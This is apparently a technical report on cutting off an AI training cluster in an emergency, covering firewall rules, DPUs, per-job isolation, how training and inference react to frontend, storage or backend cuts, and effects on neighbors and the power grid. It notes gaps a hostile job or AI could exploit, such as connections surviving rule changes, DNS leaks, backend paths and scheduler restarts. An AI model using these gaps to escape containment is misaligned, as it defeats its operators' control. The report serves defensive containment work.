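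Stateful firewalls, which track connections, often check their rules only when a connection begins, so a new rule may not cut off connections that are already open. AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* explains that when a customer changes a rule in a security group, the company's stateful firewall for cloud servers, tracked connections continue until they time out. On most AWS servers, an idle TCP connection times out after five days by default. AWS's *ConnectionTrackingConfiguration* gives the same default for P6e-GB200 GPU servers, although other servers of the same generation use 350 seconds.

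An active connection doesn't time out. AWS advises customers to send a small packet at least every five minutes to keep long-lived connections open, and a program stealing data could do the same. An operator could remove the rule that permitted a transfer, see new connections fail, and not realize that the transfer was still running.

Whether a connection survives a rule change can also depend on how broad the old rule was. AWS doesn't track some connections if the rules allow traffic to and from every address, and it cuts these off as soon as the rule changes. A remote login made under a rule for a single address would continue. AWS recommends using a network ACL, which is stateless, to stop existing connections immediately.

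Other cloud systems handle existing connections differently. On Huawei Cloud, changing a security group clears the tracked connections immediately, while a change to a network ACL affects existing traffic only after a break of about 120 seconds. Red Hat's *Bug 2097324* reports that in one version of its OpenStack cloud software, active connections continued after an administrator removed the rule that allowed them, and that the problem had no workaround. Operators therefore need to test whether a rule change cuts existing connections on their own system before an emergency, and they may have to clear the firewall's list of connections separately.

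Security groups on AWS also don't filter DNS queries to AWS's own DNS service, so a server with no permitted connections could still leak data slowly through its lookups. Customers need AWS's separate DNS firewall to filter these queries.

### Network cards with their own processors

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. It can apply the same kinds of rules that a switch does, but for a single server. This helps when operators suspect that an intruder, or an AI system running on the server, controls the server's operating system.

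The protection depends on how operators set up the card. Netris describes three modes for NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs. In NIC mode, the card behaves like an ordinary network card. In DPU mode, the card's own processor controls traffic before it reaches the server. Zero-Trust mode also prevents the server's administrator from managing the card through the server, so operators have to use its separate management connections.

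To isolate a server whose network card is a DPU in Zero-Trust mode, an operator sends the card new rules over the management network. The card then drops the server's packets, whatever the server's software does. The card can also act as a leaf switch in a VXLAN network, with its own VRFs, so the operator could instead remove the server from its virtual network. Either way, the operator should make the change before cutting the management network, because the change reaches the card over that network.

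Some products also enforce tenant boundaries with software in the server's operating system. Netris offers this for servers without DPUs, but anyone who controls the operating system could presumably disable it. Netris' software automatically selects where to enforce each access rule, whether at a switch, a DPU, the server or the network edge. This is convenient, but operators who don't trust the server would need to check where it enforces each rule.

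A DPU is also limited to controlling the traffic that passes through it. In many designs it connects the server to the frontend, while separate cards handle the backend, so a server that can't send anything through its DPU could still send data to another server over the backend. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA made a similar point at the conference, that the traditional arrangement isolates frontend traffic but not traffic between GPUs.

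The company was promoting its own product, Scale-In, which it announced in August 2026. Scale-In combines the BlueField-4 DPU with NVIDIA's Ethernet switches and management software to control traffic between servers and the rest of the data center. A feature called Astra extends this control to the backend by having BlueField-4 send rules to the server's backend network cards. The cards enforce the rules themselves, so backend traffic doesn't have to pass through the DPU. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, each tray has 800 gigabits a second of capacity through the DPU and four backend connections of 1.6 terabits a second each, for a total of 7.2 terabits a second.

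NVIDIA claims that a tenant's software can't disable or bypass these controls. If that is true, Astra would let an operator isolate a server on both networks from a single place, which would be better than changing ACLs and partitions separately. But NVIDIA's announcement doesn't describe any attempt to break the isolation. The live demonstration at Hot Chips showed the DPU monitoring traffic on the backend cards, which is easier than blocking a hostile server. Older clusters also lack the hardware Astra needs.

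NVIDIA presents Scale-In as general infrastructure for moving data, separating tenants and managing servers, but also markets it as a way to control AI agents. Gilad Shainer, the company's senior vice president of networking, said in a November interview that operators need to make sure that agents "are contained in their sandbox" (Albertson, 2026, *AI networking adds security*). Isolating a whole training cluster is a different task, but it could use the same controls.

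DPUs also add to the equipment that operators have to trust. Each card runs its own software, and operators typically manage many of them through one central system. An intruder who took over that system could remove the isolation on every server at once.

### Isolating one job on a shared cluster

A cluster often runs several jobs at once, and operators may want to isolate only one of them. Cisco distinguishes tenant-aware networks, which use VRFs and VNIs to keep customers or teams apart, from job-aware networks, which would also identify the training job each packet belongs to. Today, the scheduler has that information, but the switches generally don't.

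Cisco gives the example of a tenant with two training jobs. Job 101 uses GPUs on Servers 1 and 2, while Job 102 uses other GPUs on the same network. VXLAN and EVPN treat both jobs' traffic as the same tenant's, so nothing in the tenant's VRF prevents one job from contacting the other. If Job 101 began to behave dangerously, isolating the tenant would also cut Job 102 off from its users and outside storage, and the two jobs could still exchange data.

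An operator could get around this by asking the scheduler which servers Job 101 is using and writing an ACL for their ports. The ACL would be correct only at that moment. Cisco notes that static ACLs and VRFs don't naturally follow jobs as they move. If a server failed and the scheduler restarted Job 101 elsewhere, the ACL would no longer restrict Job 101 and would instead block whatever ran next on the old server. The operator would first have to stop the scheduler from moving the job or assigning its servers to other jobs.

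Jobs that share a server are harder to separate. Each GPU may have its own backend port, which the switch can assign to a different VRF, but the jobs usually share the server's frontend link. Shutting that link would cut off every job on the server. A DPU can give each job its own virtual network card on that link and block just one of them. The server also has to give each job only its own GPUs and network cards. As Cisco points out, the network can't correct a mistake on the server that lets a job use the wrong card.

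Cisco has proposed putting a job number in the VXLAN header field meant for group policies. The scheduler would supply the number, and switches would pass RoCE packets only between GPUs in the same tenant and job. An operator could then isolate one job from another without listing servers by hand, and the rule would still apply if the job moved.

Cisco describes this as a future direction, not a feature customers can buy. The switches would also need another way to identify jobs when two servers share a leaf switch, at least in networks like Juniper's, where traffic between those servers never gets a VXLAN header. The system would depend on the scheduler to label jobs correctly, so it would offer little protection against a job that had gained control of the scheduler. For now, operators who expect to isolate a particular job can give it whole servers and its own VRF before it starts.

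## What happens to the training job when a network is cut?

Cutting the backend fabric stops a training job within seconds because the GPUs can no longer exchange gradients. After a frontend or storage cut, the job can continue, sometimes for days, until it needs something from outside, such as new data or a replacement for a failed server. How long it continues depends partly on how the GPUs set up their connections to each other, since they do this using the frontend in many clusters.

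### How the GPUs connect to each other

Jobs on NVIDIA GPUs normally exchange data through the NVIDIA Collective Communications Library (NCCL). Training programs usually call it from PyTorch, a framework for building and training AI models. A job that runs one process per GPU starts roughly as follows:

1. The processes connect to a shared store, usually over TCP, and exchange addresses. According to PyTorch's *Distributed communication package*, start-up waits until every process has joined.
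2. One process creates an identifier for the group, and all of them use it to join, as Hu, Shen and colleagues explain in *Demystifying NCCL* (2025).
3. The processes tell each other which areas of memory to use and exchange the keys that permit remote access to them. In Juniper's *AI Use Case and Reference Design*, this information travels over the frontend.
4. The network cards open RDMA connections over the backend, and these carry the gradients.

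A job may have to repeat part of this process long after it starts. NVIDIA's *Environment Variables* says that NCCL 2.22 and later by default connects two GPUs only when they first need to exchange data. If a job runs its first evaluation after six hours and groups the GPUs differently for that evaluation, some GPUs may need new connections. NCCL retries a failed TCP connection up to 34 times, waiting a little longer each time, and gives up after about a minute.

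NCCL sometimes uses a network other than the frontend for setup. It selects network interfaces with names that start with "ib" first, which normally belong to InfiniBand cards, and administrators can choose a different one. If operators cut the frontend by blocking only the traffic that leaves the cluster, its servers can still reach each other over the frontend and set up new connections. Shutting every server's frontend port blocks this internal traffic too.

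### Cutting the frontend

If storage has its own network, an ordinary training step hardly uses the frontend. The GPUs keep exchanging gradients over RDMA connections that are already open. The job does gradually lose the services around it:

| Time after the cut | What the job loses | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | User logins, remote monitoring and remote logs | Usually none |
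| At the next step | Any coordination service outside the boundary | Training may stop |
| Within minutes | The scheduler's record of the job as healthy | None at first |
| Often within hours | Valid credentials for outside services | None until the job needs those services |
| At the next serious failure | Replacement servers and automatic restarts | Training stops |

Losing access to a remote logging service rarely interrupts the GPUs' work. A program that writes its logs to a local disk can continue until the disk is full, but one that waits for the remote service to reply could stall. Expired credentials don't affect the gradient exchange, but they may prevent the job from opening new connections to storage, even after operators restore the network.

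Meta's fault-tolerant training system is more sensitive to a network cut, because its groups of GPUs check in with a coordination service at every step. Salpekar and colleagues report that this check took 9 seconds in an early test at a scale of 100,000 GPUs, and that they reduced it to 0.7 seconds. If the service is outside the boundary, the job could lose contact with it within one 20-second step, even though the job's backend network is intact.

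A scheduler that loses contact with a server typically treats it as failed after several minutes and may then restart its job on other machines. The scheduler can't tell the isolated servers to stop, so the original job could keep running inside the boundary while a second copy, started from the last checkpoint, trains outside it. Operators should suspend automatic restarts for the job before they cut the frontend.

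Cutting the network also limits how the job can recover from failures. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modeling the performance of large training runs, describes three levels of recovery, which cover process crashes, hardware failures, and unexplained job failures. The training software handles the first, and the Kubernetes scheduler detects the other two and restarts the affected parts. With the scheduler outside the boundary, only recovery from process crashes still works.

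The time until the next failure depends mostly on cluster size. On a recurring Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 63 servers, like the one Lablup studied, would run for about a week between interruptions. Training on a small cluster might therefore continue for days after a frontend cut if it had enough data and somewhere to save checkpoints.

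### Cutting the storage

Many clusters reach their storage over the frontend network, so cutting that network may also cut off storage. Training then continues until the servers run out of data or the job has to save a checkpoint. The time until the data runs out is the amount each server holds in memory divided by the rate at which the server uses it.

Suppose each server holds 48 gigabytes of images and text and uses 40 megabytes a second. The data will last 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. Suppose also that the job follows Meta's schedule, with 20-second steps and a checkpoint every 100 steps, or 33 minutes and 20 seconds. Operators cut the storage 10 minutes after a checkpoint:

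| Time after the cut | What happens | Steps since the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The servers continue with the data in memory | 30 |
| 20 minutes | The first servers run out of data, and the rest soon wait for them | 90 |
| About 30 minutes | PyTorch's default 10-minute timeout expires and the processes crash | 90 |

The job crashes before its next checkpoint, which was due 23 minutes and 20 seconds after the cut. The crash erases the model from the GPUs' memory, so the job loses 90 steps, or half an hour of training. On the 98,304 GPUs in Meta's largest experiment, that would be 49,152 GPU-hours. If operators restore the storage before the timeout, the job may continue without losing anything, provided the file system waits for the storage to return instead of reporting an error to the program.

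Text takes up much less space than images. If each server used only 1 megabyte a second, the same 48 gigabytes would last more than 13 hours. A job that waits for each save to finish would stop sooner, at the checkpoint 23 minutes and 20 seconds after the cut, with 100 steps unsaved.

Many jobs, including those on Lablup's cluster, keep training while a checkpoint moves from main memory to storage. After a cut, such a job could continue until the next save needs the same memory. In the example, that would be 56 minutes and 40 seconds after the cut, with 200 steps at risk. Saving in the background therefore lets the job run longer but can double the work it loses.

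The cut could stop some jobs much sooner. Meta's job records its position in the training data after every step, so if it waits for that small write to finish, it would stop within about 20 seconds.

Operators who want the job to survive a storage cut can let it save checkpoints inside the boundary. Meta's Grand Teton servers, for example, have their own solid-state drives. But each server normally saves only its part of the model, so losing one drive could make the whole checkpoint unusable unless another server has a copy of that part.

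### Cutting the backend

GPUs exchange data over the backend network several times in every training step, so if it goes down for every server, they stop making progress at the next exchange. The job takes longer to fail because several layers of software and hardware first wait for the network to recover.

The network cards time out first. NCCL sets how long each card waits for an acknowledgment to 4.096 microseconds × 2<sup>*t*</sup>. By default *t* is 20, which gives about 4.3 seconds, and the card retries seven times, so it should report an error after roughly 30 seconds, although the exact time depends on the hardware. Before NCCL 2.23, the default was 18, which gives about 8 seconds in total. With recent software, a job could survive an accidental cut if someone reversed it within half a minute.

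When NCCL reports the error, a PyTorch background thread called the watchdog detects it. According to PyTorch (2025), the watchdog ends the process by default. A second thread can end the process if the watchdog gets stuck.

Some GPUs may not receive an error, for instance because they were waiting for data and had nothing to send. PyTorch's general timeout covers these cases. It defaults to 10 minutes for operations that use NCCL and 30 minutes for those that use other communication libraries. When the timeout expires, PyTorch deliberately crashes the process, because continuing after a failed exchange could mean calculating with corrupted data. The program that launched the job may stop the remaining processes before then, once it detects that one has failed.

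The GPUs might still appear to be training during this period. Salpekar and colleagues explain that in NCCL and similar libraries, a small program on the GPU keeps checking for new data while it waits. A monitor that counts a GPU as busy whenever it runs any program could therefore show full activity on a stalled cluster. The number of completed steps is a better measure of progress.

A cut that removes only some of a server's backend links might not stop the job. In *Reliable and Resilient Collective Communication Library for LLM Training and Serving*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) present software that moves connections from a failed network card to the others in the same server. They developed it because network faults can waste 10 to 15 percent of GPU hours.

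A restarted job might also use another route, because NCCL can use ordinary TCP if RDMA isn't available, as Hu and colleagues explain. If the operators have shut the backend ports but left the frontend open, training could resume over the frontend, though slowly.

Blocking traffic with an access-control list or a partition key may have a different effect, because the ports still appear to work. NVIDIA's *Networking Troubleshooting* warns that NCCL may try to use an IP interface that is on but can't reach the other servers, which would make start-up fail or hang. A similar problem could affect the RDMA cards.

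With both networks down, the GPUs in one server can still exchange data over NVLink. They can't continue a job that needs thousands of GPUs, but they could run a smaller model.

### When a cut splits the job in two

In ordinary synchronous training, both parts of a divided job stop, because each needs gradients from the other. Newer systems can let one part continue. They divide the GPUs into groups, each with a complete copy of the model, and the groups exchange gradients only at the end of a step.

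Salpekar and colleagues tested this with 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs in four buildings. Suppose operators disconnect one building's backend from the others, and the building contains three whole groups. The remaining nine groups could continue as follows:

1. The exchange of gradients with the disconnected groups fails. Meta's system allows 60 seconds before it treats a group as failed.
2. The lead process in each remaining group asks the group's other processes whether they finished the exchange. If any didn't, the group discards its gradients before they change the model.
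3. The coordination service identifies the healthy groups, and these form new connections with one another.
4. The healthy groups repeat the step if necessary and continue with less data per step.

The cut has to fall between groups. A cut within a group stops the whole group, because its GPUs share a single copy of the model. Cutting off a random selection of servers could therefore stop every group.

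The three disconnected groups hold three complete copies of the model, so they could keep training if the coordination service allowed it. If they can't reach the service, they should stop. If the service is on their side of the boundary, they could continue and the other nine groups would stop. Such services usually require a majority of their own machines to agree, which prevents both sides from continuing at once.

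If operators started a second coordination service so that both sides of the cut could train, the two sides would end up with different models. Reconnecting the sides could then overwrite one model, because Meta's system treats the groups that have completed the most steps as healthy, and the other groups copy the healthy groups' model. Operators would need to save both models before reconnecting.

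In the experiment, the researchers shut down one group, and the other 11 took about three minutes to resume. A system that smooths changes in power use caused 45 seconds of the delay, and a software bug caused another 45. Meta has since fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the power delay, so Salpekar and colleagues expect future pauses to last about 1.5 minutes. When the failed group returned, it delayed the others by about 100 seconds.

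Losing some groups for a while doesn't seem to harm the model. The researchers trained smaller models on 256 GPUs and removed up to three groups at a time, sometimes for 4,000 steps. The models' accuracy fluctuated but eventually matched that of models trained without interruptions. This is good evidence for the method, though they couldn't afford to repeat the comparison at full scale.

Other developers can build similar systems with NCCL, but the training program has to support it. NVIDIA's *Building scalable and fault tolerant NCCL applications* describes how the remaining processes can abandon the old group and form a new one, which a function added in NCCL 2.27 simplifies. NVIDIA's *Communicator Creation and Management Functions* covers adding processes to a group, where a coordinating process gives new members an identifier they need to join. A job that has lost its frontend might be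 unable to distribute that identifier, so it could continue with fewer processes after a failure but not add new ones.

### How often large jobs already stop

Large training jobs stop so often that operators have plenty of experience restarting them. When Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, something failed about every three hours. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that recovery could take tens of minutes.

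Companies have since become better at recovering. Meta's later job with about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97 percent for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Over three months, ByteDance's system identified 38,236 failures with a clear error and 5,948 without one, or nearly 500 a day in total.

Network faults cause relatively few of these interruptions. On Meta's job with 32,000 GPUs, switches and cables accounted for 5.3 percent of interruptions, compared with 22.9 percent for GPU memory. Another 9 percent were NCCL timeouts, which can have many causes. A sudden cut to the backend network would look much like these timeouts at first, so the automatic recovery system might try to restart the job before anyone flagged the cut as deliberate.

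Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, almost three times as often as if the smaller job's failure rate had risen in proportion to the number of servers. If every GPU has to restart, recovery takes up to 10 minutes, and the job spends only 44 percent of its time training. The researchers estimate that dividing the GPUs into separate groups would raise this to 80 percent.

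Much of the recovery time goes to setting up connections. Starting NCCL took Meta 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000, even with its own faster version of NCCL. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* explains that in the standard version, the last process could wait 100 seconds to reach the machine that helps the processes find each other. *FFTrainer* mentions setup times of more than 1,000 seconds on other systems with only 2,048 GPUs.

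### Reinforcement learning and inference

The timelines above are for pretraining, in which a model learns from a large, fixed collection of data. Reinforcement learning depends on more machines. The model attempts tasks, and other programs or models score the attempts. The training job uses the scores to update the model, then sends the new parameters to the servers that generate the next attempts.

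Any of these parts may be outside the boundary. For example, a model learning to write software may need separate servers to run its code, and a model learning to do research may need the internet. If the cut blocks these services, training will stop when the job runs out of scored attempts. A job with five minutes' worth of scored attempts would last about five minutes, even with a working backend and plenty of storage. But if everything the job needs is inside the cluster, such as a set of math problems and a program that checks the answers, reinforcement learning could continue for as long as pretraining could.

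A network cut usually disrupts inference soonest. Users' requests arrive over the frontend, so cutting it blocks new requests and the answers to those in progress. The GPUs soon have nothing to do, but they can still run the model for any program inside the cluster, including an AI agent already working there.

A backend cut affects inference only if the model runs on more than one server. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* reports that in Meta's tests with 4 to 16 servers, generating one token for each request took 19 to 45 milliseconds with the company's improved software. The servers exchange data during each of these steps, so a cut would interrupt answers almost immediately. Wang and colleagues note that the system then has to reprocess the affected requests. Recovery can still be simpler than in training, because servers that hold a complete copy of the model can keep answering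 requests without the others.

### Lost work and restarting

A cluster's GPUs can keep computing after its outside connections are closed. If the scheduler, storage and spare servers are all inside the boundary, a training job could run to completion. If the job crashes, other software in the cluster can still use the GPUs. To stop the computing, operators have to end the job and prevent it from restarting, preferably before they close the management connections they would use to do so.

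The amount of work at risk depends mainly on the time since the last complete checkpoint. If a cut stops the job at a random moment, the average loss is half the interval between checkpoints, or about 17 minutes on Meta's schedule and 67 minutes on Lablup's. Operators could avoid most of this loss by saving a checkpoint just before the cut. On Lablup's cluster, transferring the checkpoint to storage would take only tens of seconds. But saving it would also put a fresh copy of the model in storage, which is a bad idea if operators are trying to keep the model from leaving and other machines can read that storage.

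If the job is still running when the operators restore its connections, they should first save its current state and make sure the scheduler hasn't started another copy. If it has crashed, they need to find the last complete checkpoint, replace any failed servers and let the GPUs reconnect. Loading the checkpoint took a median of 31 minutes on Lablup's cluster. On Meta's system, the first step after a restart can take several minutes because the software has to prepare data and compile parts of the program.

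When operators suspect that an intruder or the model itself has interfered with the training, the latest checkpoint may not be safe to use. They might have to return to one from before the incident, and could lose days of work instead of minutes. The job must also resume at the point in its training data that matches the checkpoint. Meta requires its jobs to use each batch of data exactly once, but the jobs record their position in the data far more often than they save a checkpoint. After a full restart, an operator who combined the newest position with the last checkpoint could skip up to 99 steps of data.

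## Would the other workloads keep running?

The other workloads should keep running if operators cut only the links that carry the target cluster's traffic, and if nothing outside the cluster relies on a machine inside it. The second condition is harder to check, because other workloads may have undocumented dependencies on the cluster's storage or name servers. They may also share its electricity supply, so if thousands of GPUs stop suddenly, this can affect workloads that have no network connection to the cluster.

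### Four arrangements

How much a cut would disturb the neighbors depends on where the cluster sits and who else uses its equipment.

| Arrangement | What the cluster shares with its neighbors | What a correct cut would break for them |
|---|---|---|
| Its own hall and switches | Core frontend switches, storage, identity and name services, power | Anything they use that sits inside the hall |
| A tenant's cage in a colocation building | Power, cooling, sometimes the landlord's internet routers | Almost nothing |
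| A slice of a shared cloud cluster | Leaf and spine switches, storage, control software | Almost nothing, but a mistake could reach many tenants |
| Training and inference on the same servers | The servers and often their network cards | Inference on those servers |

A cluster with its own hall and switches has relatively few cables leading out, and operators can shut those off without changing anything a neighbor uses. But a hall with its own electrical equipment may still share a network with other halls. Ardestani and colleagues describe a 150-megawatt Meta site with five buildings of four halls each. Each hall has three main switchboards, and Meta treats it as a separate failure domain. The backend fabric joins all five buildings, so isolating one hall would interrupt any job that also used GPUs in the others. It could also cut off storage or data-processing servers that GPUs elsewhere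 need.

In a colocation building, the landlord provides space, power and cooling, and each tenant usually installs its own switches in a locked cage. Cables called cross-connects run from the cage to telecom carriers, cloud providers and sometimes other tenants. Disconnecting one tenant's cables leaves everyone else's in place, so the other tenants' workloads would usually keep running. The main exceptions are when a neighbor buys a service from that tenant, or when the tenant gets its internet access through the landlord's routers. In the second case, someone has to block the tenant's port on a router that also serves other cages.

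Cloud tenants share far more. Cisco notes that dedicated clusters are simple to isolate but inefficient, because one group's GPUs can sit idle while another group waits. On a shared cluster, operators must rely on the partitions, VRFs and access-control lists described earlier.

Even a correct cut can affect a cloud's other customers, because the scheduler may restart the isolated job on other servers and take up spare capacity they were counting on.

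Mixing training and inference causes the most direct conflict. Meta's 83,000-GPU cluster, for example, can run either. If a server is training one model and answering users' requests with another, shutting its frontend port also stops the answers. Operators can avoid this by first sending the requests to servers outside the boundary, provided those servers have spare capacity. Suppose five clusters share the requests equally and operators partition one of them. The other four would each handle 25 percent more. If they were 70 percent busy, they would rise to about 88 percent and users may notice nothing. Starting from 85 percent, they would need 106 percent of their capacity, so some requests would be delayed or rejected.

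### The systems that clusters share

A shared storage system should keep working when one cluster is cut off, though some programs may have to wait. In many shared file systems, a server that is writing to a file holds a lock that prevents others from changing it. If that server disappears, other machines that need the file must wait until the storage system treats the server as failed and releases the lock. Programs that use only their own files should not have to wait, and they may run faster because the isolated cluster no longer competes with them for bandwidth. Closing the storage system's own ports would be much worse, because it would cut off every machine that uses the storage.

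The storage may also be inside the boundary. In Juniper's two-cluster lab, keeping storage with one cluster would have cut the other off from it. Operators can avoid this by giving each cluster separate storage, or by copying the other workloads' files elsewhere in advance, but neither is quick to arrange in an emergency.

Spine switches are less of a problem if operators close only the ports that lead to the cluster, because shutting down whole switches reduces the bandwidth available to other workloads. With four spine switches, losing one leaves 75 percent of the bandwidth between leaf switches. Ordinary web traffic might fit in that, but another training job that exchanges gradients at full speed would slow down.

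Neighbors can run without a scheduler for a while, since it mostly starts jobs and does little for those already running. For example, according to the status page of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer, administrators expected an update to the Slurm scheduler during planned maintenance in October 2026 to stop new work from starting for about ten minutes. They did not expect the rolling update on the compute servers to affect users' work. If a fenced-off cluster contained a site's only scheduler, its neighbors could therefore finish many of their current jobs, but their GPUs would gradually go idle.

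Identity and name services can fail with a similar delay. Computers store recent name lookups for a limited time, often minutes or hours. If the only name server is inside the boundary, programs outside keep working until their stored lookups expire, then lose contact with one another at different times. An operator who checked the other workloads five minutes after the cut might see nothing wrong. Running at least one copy of each service on each side of the boundary avoids this problem if the copies can work independently.

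Network control software is the most dangerous thing to share because it can change every switch it manages. Operators may have to pause it to keep it from undoing an emergency cut, and other data center users who need a replacement server would have to wait.

Operators could find many of these dependencies by recording which outside machines connect to the cluster over several weeks. They might still miss a backup that runs once a quarter, or a standby name server that nobody uses until the main one fails.

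### How a small change can spread

A rule that covers too many addresses can do far more damage than intended. Suppose the cluster uses the 256 addresses in the range 10.1.1.0/24, where 24 is the number of leading bits that are fixed. If someone types 16 instead of 24, the rule covers all 65,536 addresses that begin with 10.1, which could include the storage system and several neighbors. Management software then copies the mistake to every switch in the group within seconds.

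Route changes can also trigger more route changes as switches react to them. Suppose a cluster has 500 servers with eight backend addresses each, and its switches announce a separate route for every address. Withdrawing them all produces 4,000 changes. If 100 other leaf switches hold those routes, they have to delete 400,000 entries in total. Modern switches should cope with that, but a switch could become so busy with updates that it stops sending the regular messages that show it is working. Its neighbors then withdraw all the routes that pass through it, including other tenants' routes, which creates more updates for the other switches. Announcing one route for a whole range of addresses keeps the number of changes small.

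Google had an outage of the first kind on June 2, 2019. A configuration change meant for a small number of servers in one region also reached servers in several neighboring regions, and those regions stopped using more than half of their network capacity. YouTube, Gmail and Google Cloud were slow or unavailable to many users for around four hours. Google's engineers detected the problem within seconds, but the congestion slowed their efforts to restore the correct configuration.

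Facebook's outage on October 4, 2021, spread further. During routine maintenance, the company issued a command to assess the capacity of its backbone, the network that joins its data centers. The command disconnected the backbone instead, and a tool meant to block such mistakes failed because of a bug. The company's name servers were configured to withdraw their routes if they lost contact with the data centers. Once they withdrew those routes, the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook, even though the name servers were still working.

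The out-of-band network failed too, and the loss of name services disabled many of the internal tools engineers would have used to investigate. They had to travel to the data centers and get past physical security. The outage lasted about six hours. Both companies had expert staff and were making planned changes. Operators who partition a cluster would use similar commands under more pressure, so before sending a command they need to limit which switches it can reach.

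### What happens to the power

Facebook's outage also reduced its electricity use, with reported drops of tens of megawatts at individual data centers. The company worried that bringing all the load back at once could endanger its electrical systems. Training clusters make this problem worse because their GPUs all calculate at the same time, then all wait for the gradient exchange.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports measurements from a large job on H100 servers. A GPU's power use can approach its rated maximum during calculation and fall almost to the idle level during communication. Each cycle lasts from about a second to a few tens of seconds, depending on the job. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on a rack power supply that smooths these changes, reports that an H100's power use falls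 by about 80 percent almost instantly. An H100 can use 700 watts, so the power use of 50,000 of them could fall by 28 megawatts within milliseconds.

*Characterization and Risks of Emerging Large Loads* (2025) includes measurements from a 50-megawatt section of a 200-megawatt training site. The report is by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid. At its fastest, demand changed at 1.9 times the base load per second for about a quarter of a second. If the base is the section's full load, demand changed by roughly 24 megawatts in that time.

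A training site therefore already has to handle sudden drops in load. Normally power use rises again when the GPUs resume calculating, but after a backend cut they stall at the next gradient exchange, so power use stays low. A frontend cut barely changes power use while the job can keep training.

Meta's method of smoothing its power use could delay the fall. Ardestani and colleagues describe a program that runs alongside the training job and fills the pauses with meaningless calculations, using up to 800 watts per GPU and slowing training by less than 3 percent. If the backend failed, the program could keep the GPUs busy while the job waited. Someone has to turn it on for each job, so it would presumably end when the job's processes crashed. With 83,000 GPUs, up to 66 megawatts of artificial load could then disappear at about the same time.

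#### Could the fall affect the neighbors?

When a large user suddenly stops drawing power, the grid briefly has more generation than demand, and the voltage nearby tends to rise. NVIDIA warns that sudden changes can cause voltage spikes or sags for other grid customers. Data centers often have equipment that switches them to backup power when the voltage moves outside a set range. If stopping one cluster pushes the voltage out of that range, its neighbors may disconnect from the grid as well.

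Such a chain reaction happened in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026. According to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt power line out of service. Data centers responded by switching to backup generation, which removed 2,970 megawatts of load from the grid. That raised the voltage, and a second group of data centers with 1,099 megawatts of load also disconnected. PJM estimates the total load lost at about 3,800 megawatts. It brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

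This event began with a power-line fault, and its first wave was about a hundred times as large as the 28-megawatt drop in the H100 example. It shows how one group disconnecting from the grid can cause others to disconnect, but it doesn't suggest that partitioning an ordinary cluster would do so. Dominion, the utility in that area, limits the load on a single substation to 300 megawatts and requires that one or two equipment failures disconnect no more than that. A 28-megawatt drop is well within what it plans for.

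The largest AI sites are closer to the size at which a sudden drop in demand could endanger the grid. Ardestani and colleagues describe their 150-megawatt data center as part of a one-gigawatt buildout. Cuthrell (2026) reports in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* that NERC issued its most serious alert about computing loads in May 2026, after events in which more than 1,000 megawatts of demand left the grid within seconds. A job that used a whole gigawatt site could cause a similar drop if its backend failed everywhere at once.

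Repeated swings in power draw can be more harmful than a single large one. Choukse and colleagues found that most of the variation in their training job's power draw occurred between 0.2 and 3 times a second. Long transmission lines and groups of generators have natural frequencies in this range, so a load that swings at the same rate can make them oscillate increasingly strongly. A clean cut removes this risk because the job's power draw stops swinging. A cut that fails and recovers every few seconds, for example because a controller keeps reversing it, might start a new series of swings.

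Other workloads in the building have less protection than the grid does. NERC notes that AI training sites commonly leave their servers off the uninterruptible power supply, the batteries that keep a traditional data center running through brief faults, and rely on checkpoints instead. A neighboring training cluster might therefore crash during a disturbance while storage and office servers keep running. At ARCHER2, a power flicker on October 12, 2026, took 600 servers offline and interrupted some jobs. The service continued on the remaining servers, and the operators marked the problem resolved about two hours later.

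Inference strains the power supply less than training does. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says it does not create the same electrical patterns as training, and NERC reached the same conclusion a year earlier. Requests arrive at different times, so the GPUs don't start and stop together. But a network cut would still leave them all idle at about the same time.

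#### Stopping more gently

Newer GPUs can make the drop in power more gradual. NVIDIA's GB200 lets operators set a minimum power level, how long the GPU keeps drawing that much after its work stops, and how fast its power may then fall. At 20 watts a second per GPU, for example, the power draw of a cluster of 83,000 GPUs would fall by about 1.7 megawatts a second. The feature works inside the GPU, so it should continue after a network cut, but operators have to choose the settings beforehand.

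Holding GPUs to a minimum power draw also wastes electricity. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a minimum of 90 percent of the GPU's rated power raised energy use by 10.5 percent. Batteries or capacitors in each rack waste much less, and *EasyRider* uses them to spread millisecond changes in power draw over 30 seconds or more. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage with GPU controls, because enough storage to cover a full start or stop would take up a lot of space and cost too much for such a rare event.

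A network cut can also separate servers from the software that manages their power. At Meta, a controller called Dimmer checks each switchboard every second and lowers GPU power limits when the load approaches 97 percent of the switchboard's capacity. If a server stops receiving the controller's regular signal, it returns to a preset safe limit, so an isolated cluster should be unable to overload equipment it shares with other servers. But the controller can no longer slow the isolated GPUs, so any further power reduction would have to come from the other servers on the same switchboard.

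Operators who have a few minutes before they cut the backend can avoid most of these problems by lowering the GPUs' power limits in steps or ending the job one group of servers at a time. They may not need to do either if they leave the backend running and close only the outside connections.

### The supercomputers taken offline in May 2020

The best-documented disconnections of whole clusters happened in May 2020, when intruders used stolen login credentials to move between European supercomputers. These machines ran scientific simulations, mostly on CPUs, but like AI training clusters, they had fast internal networks, shared storage and job schedulers. Their operators disconnected them in quite different ways.

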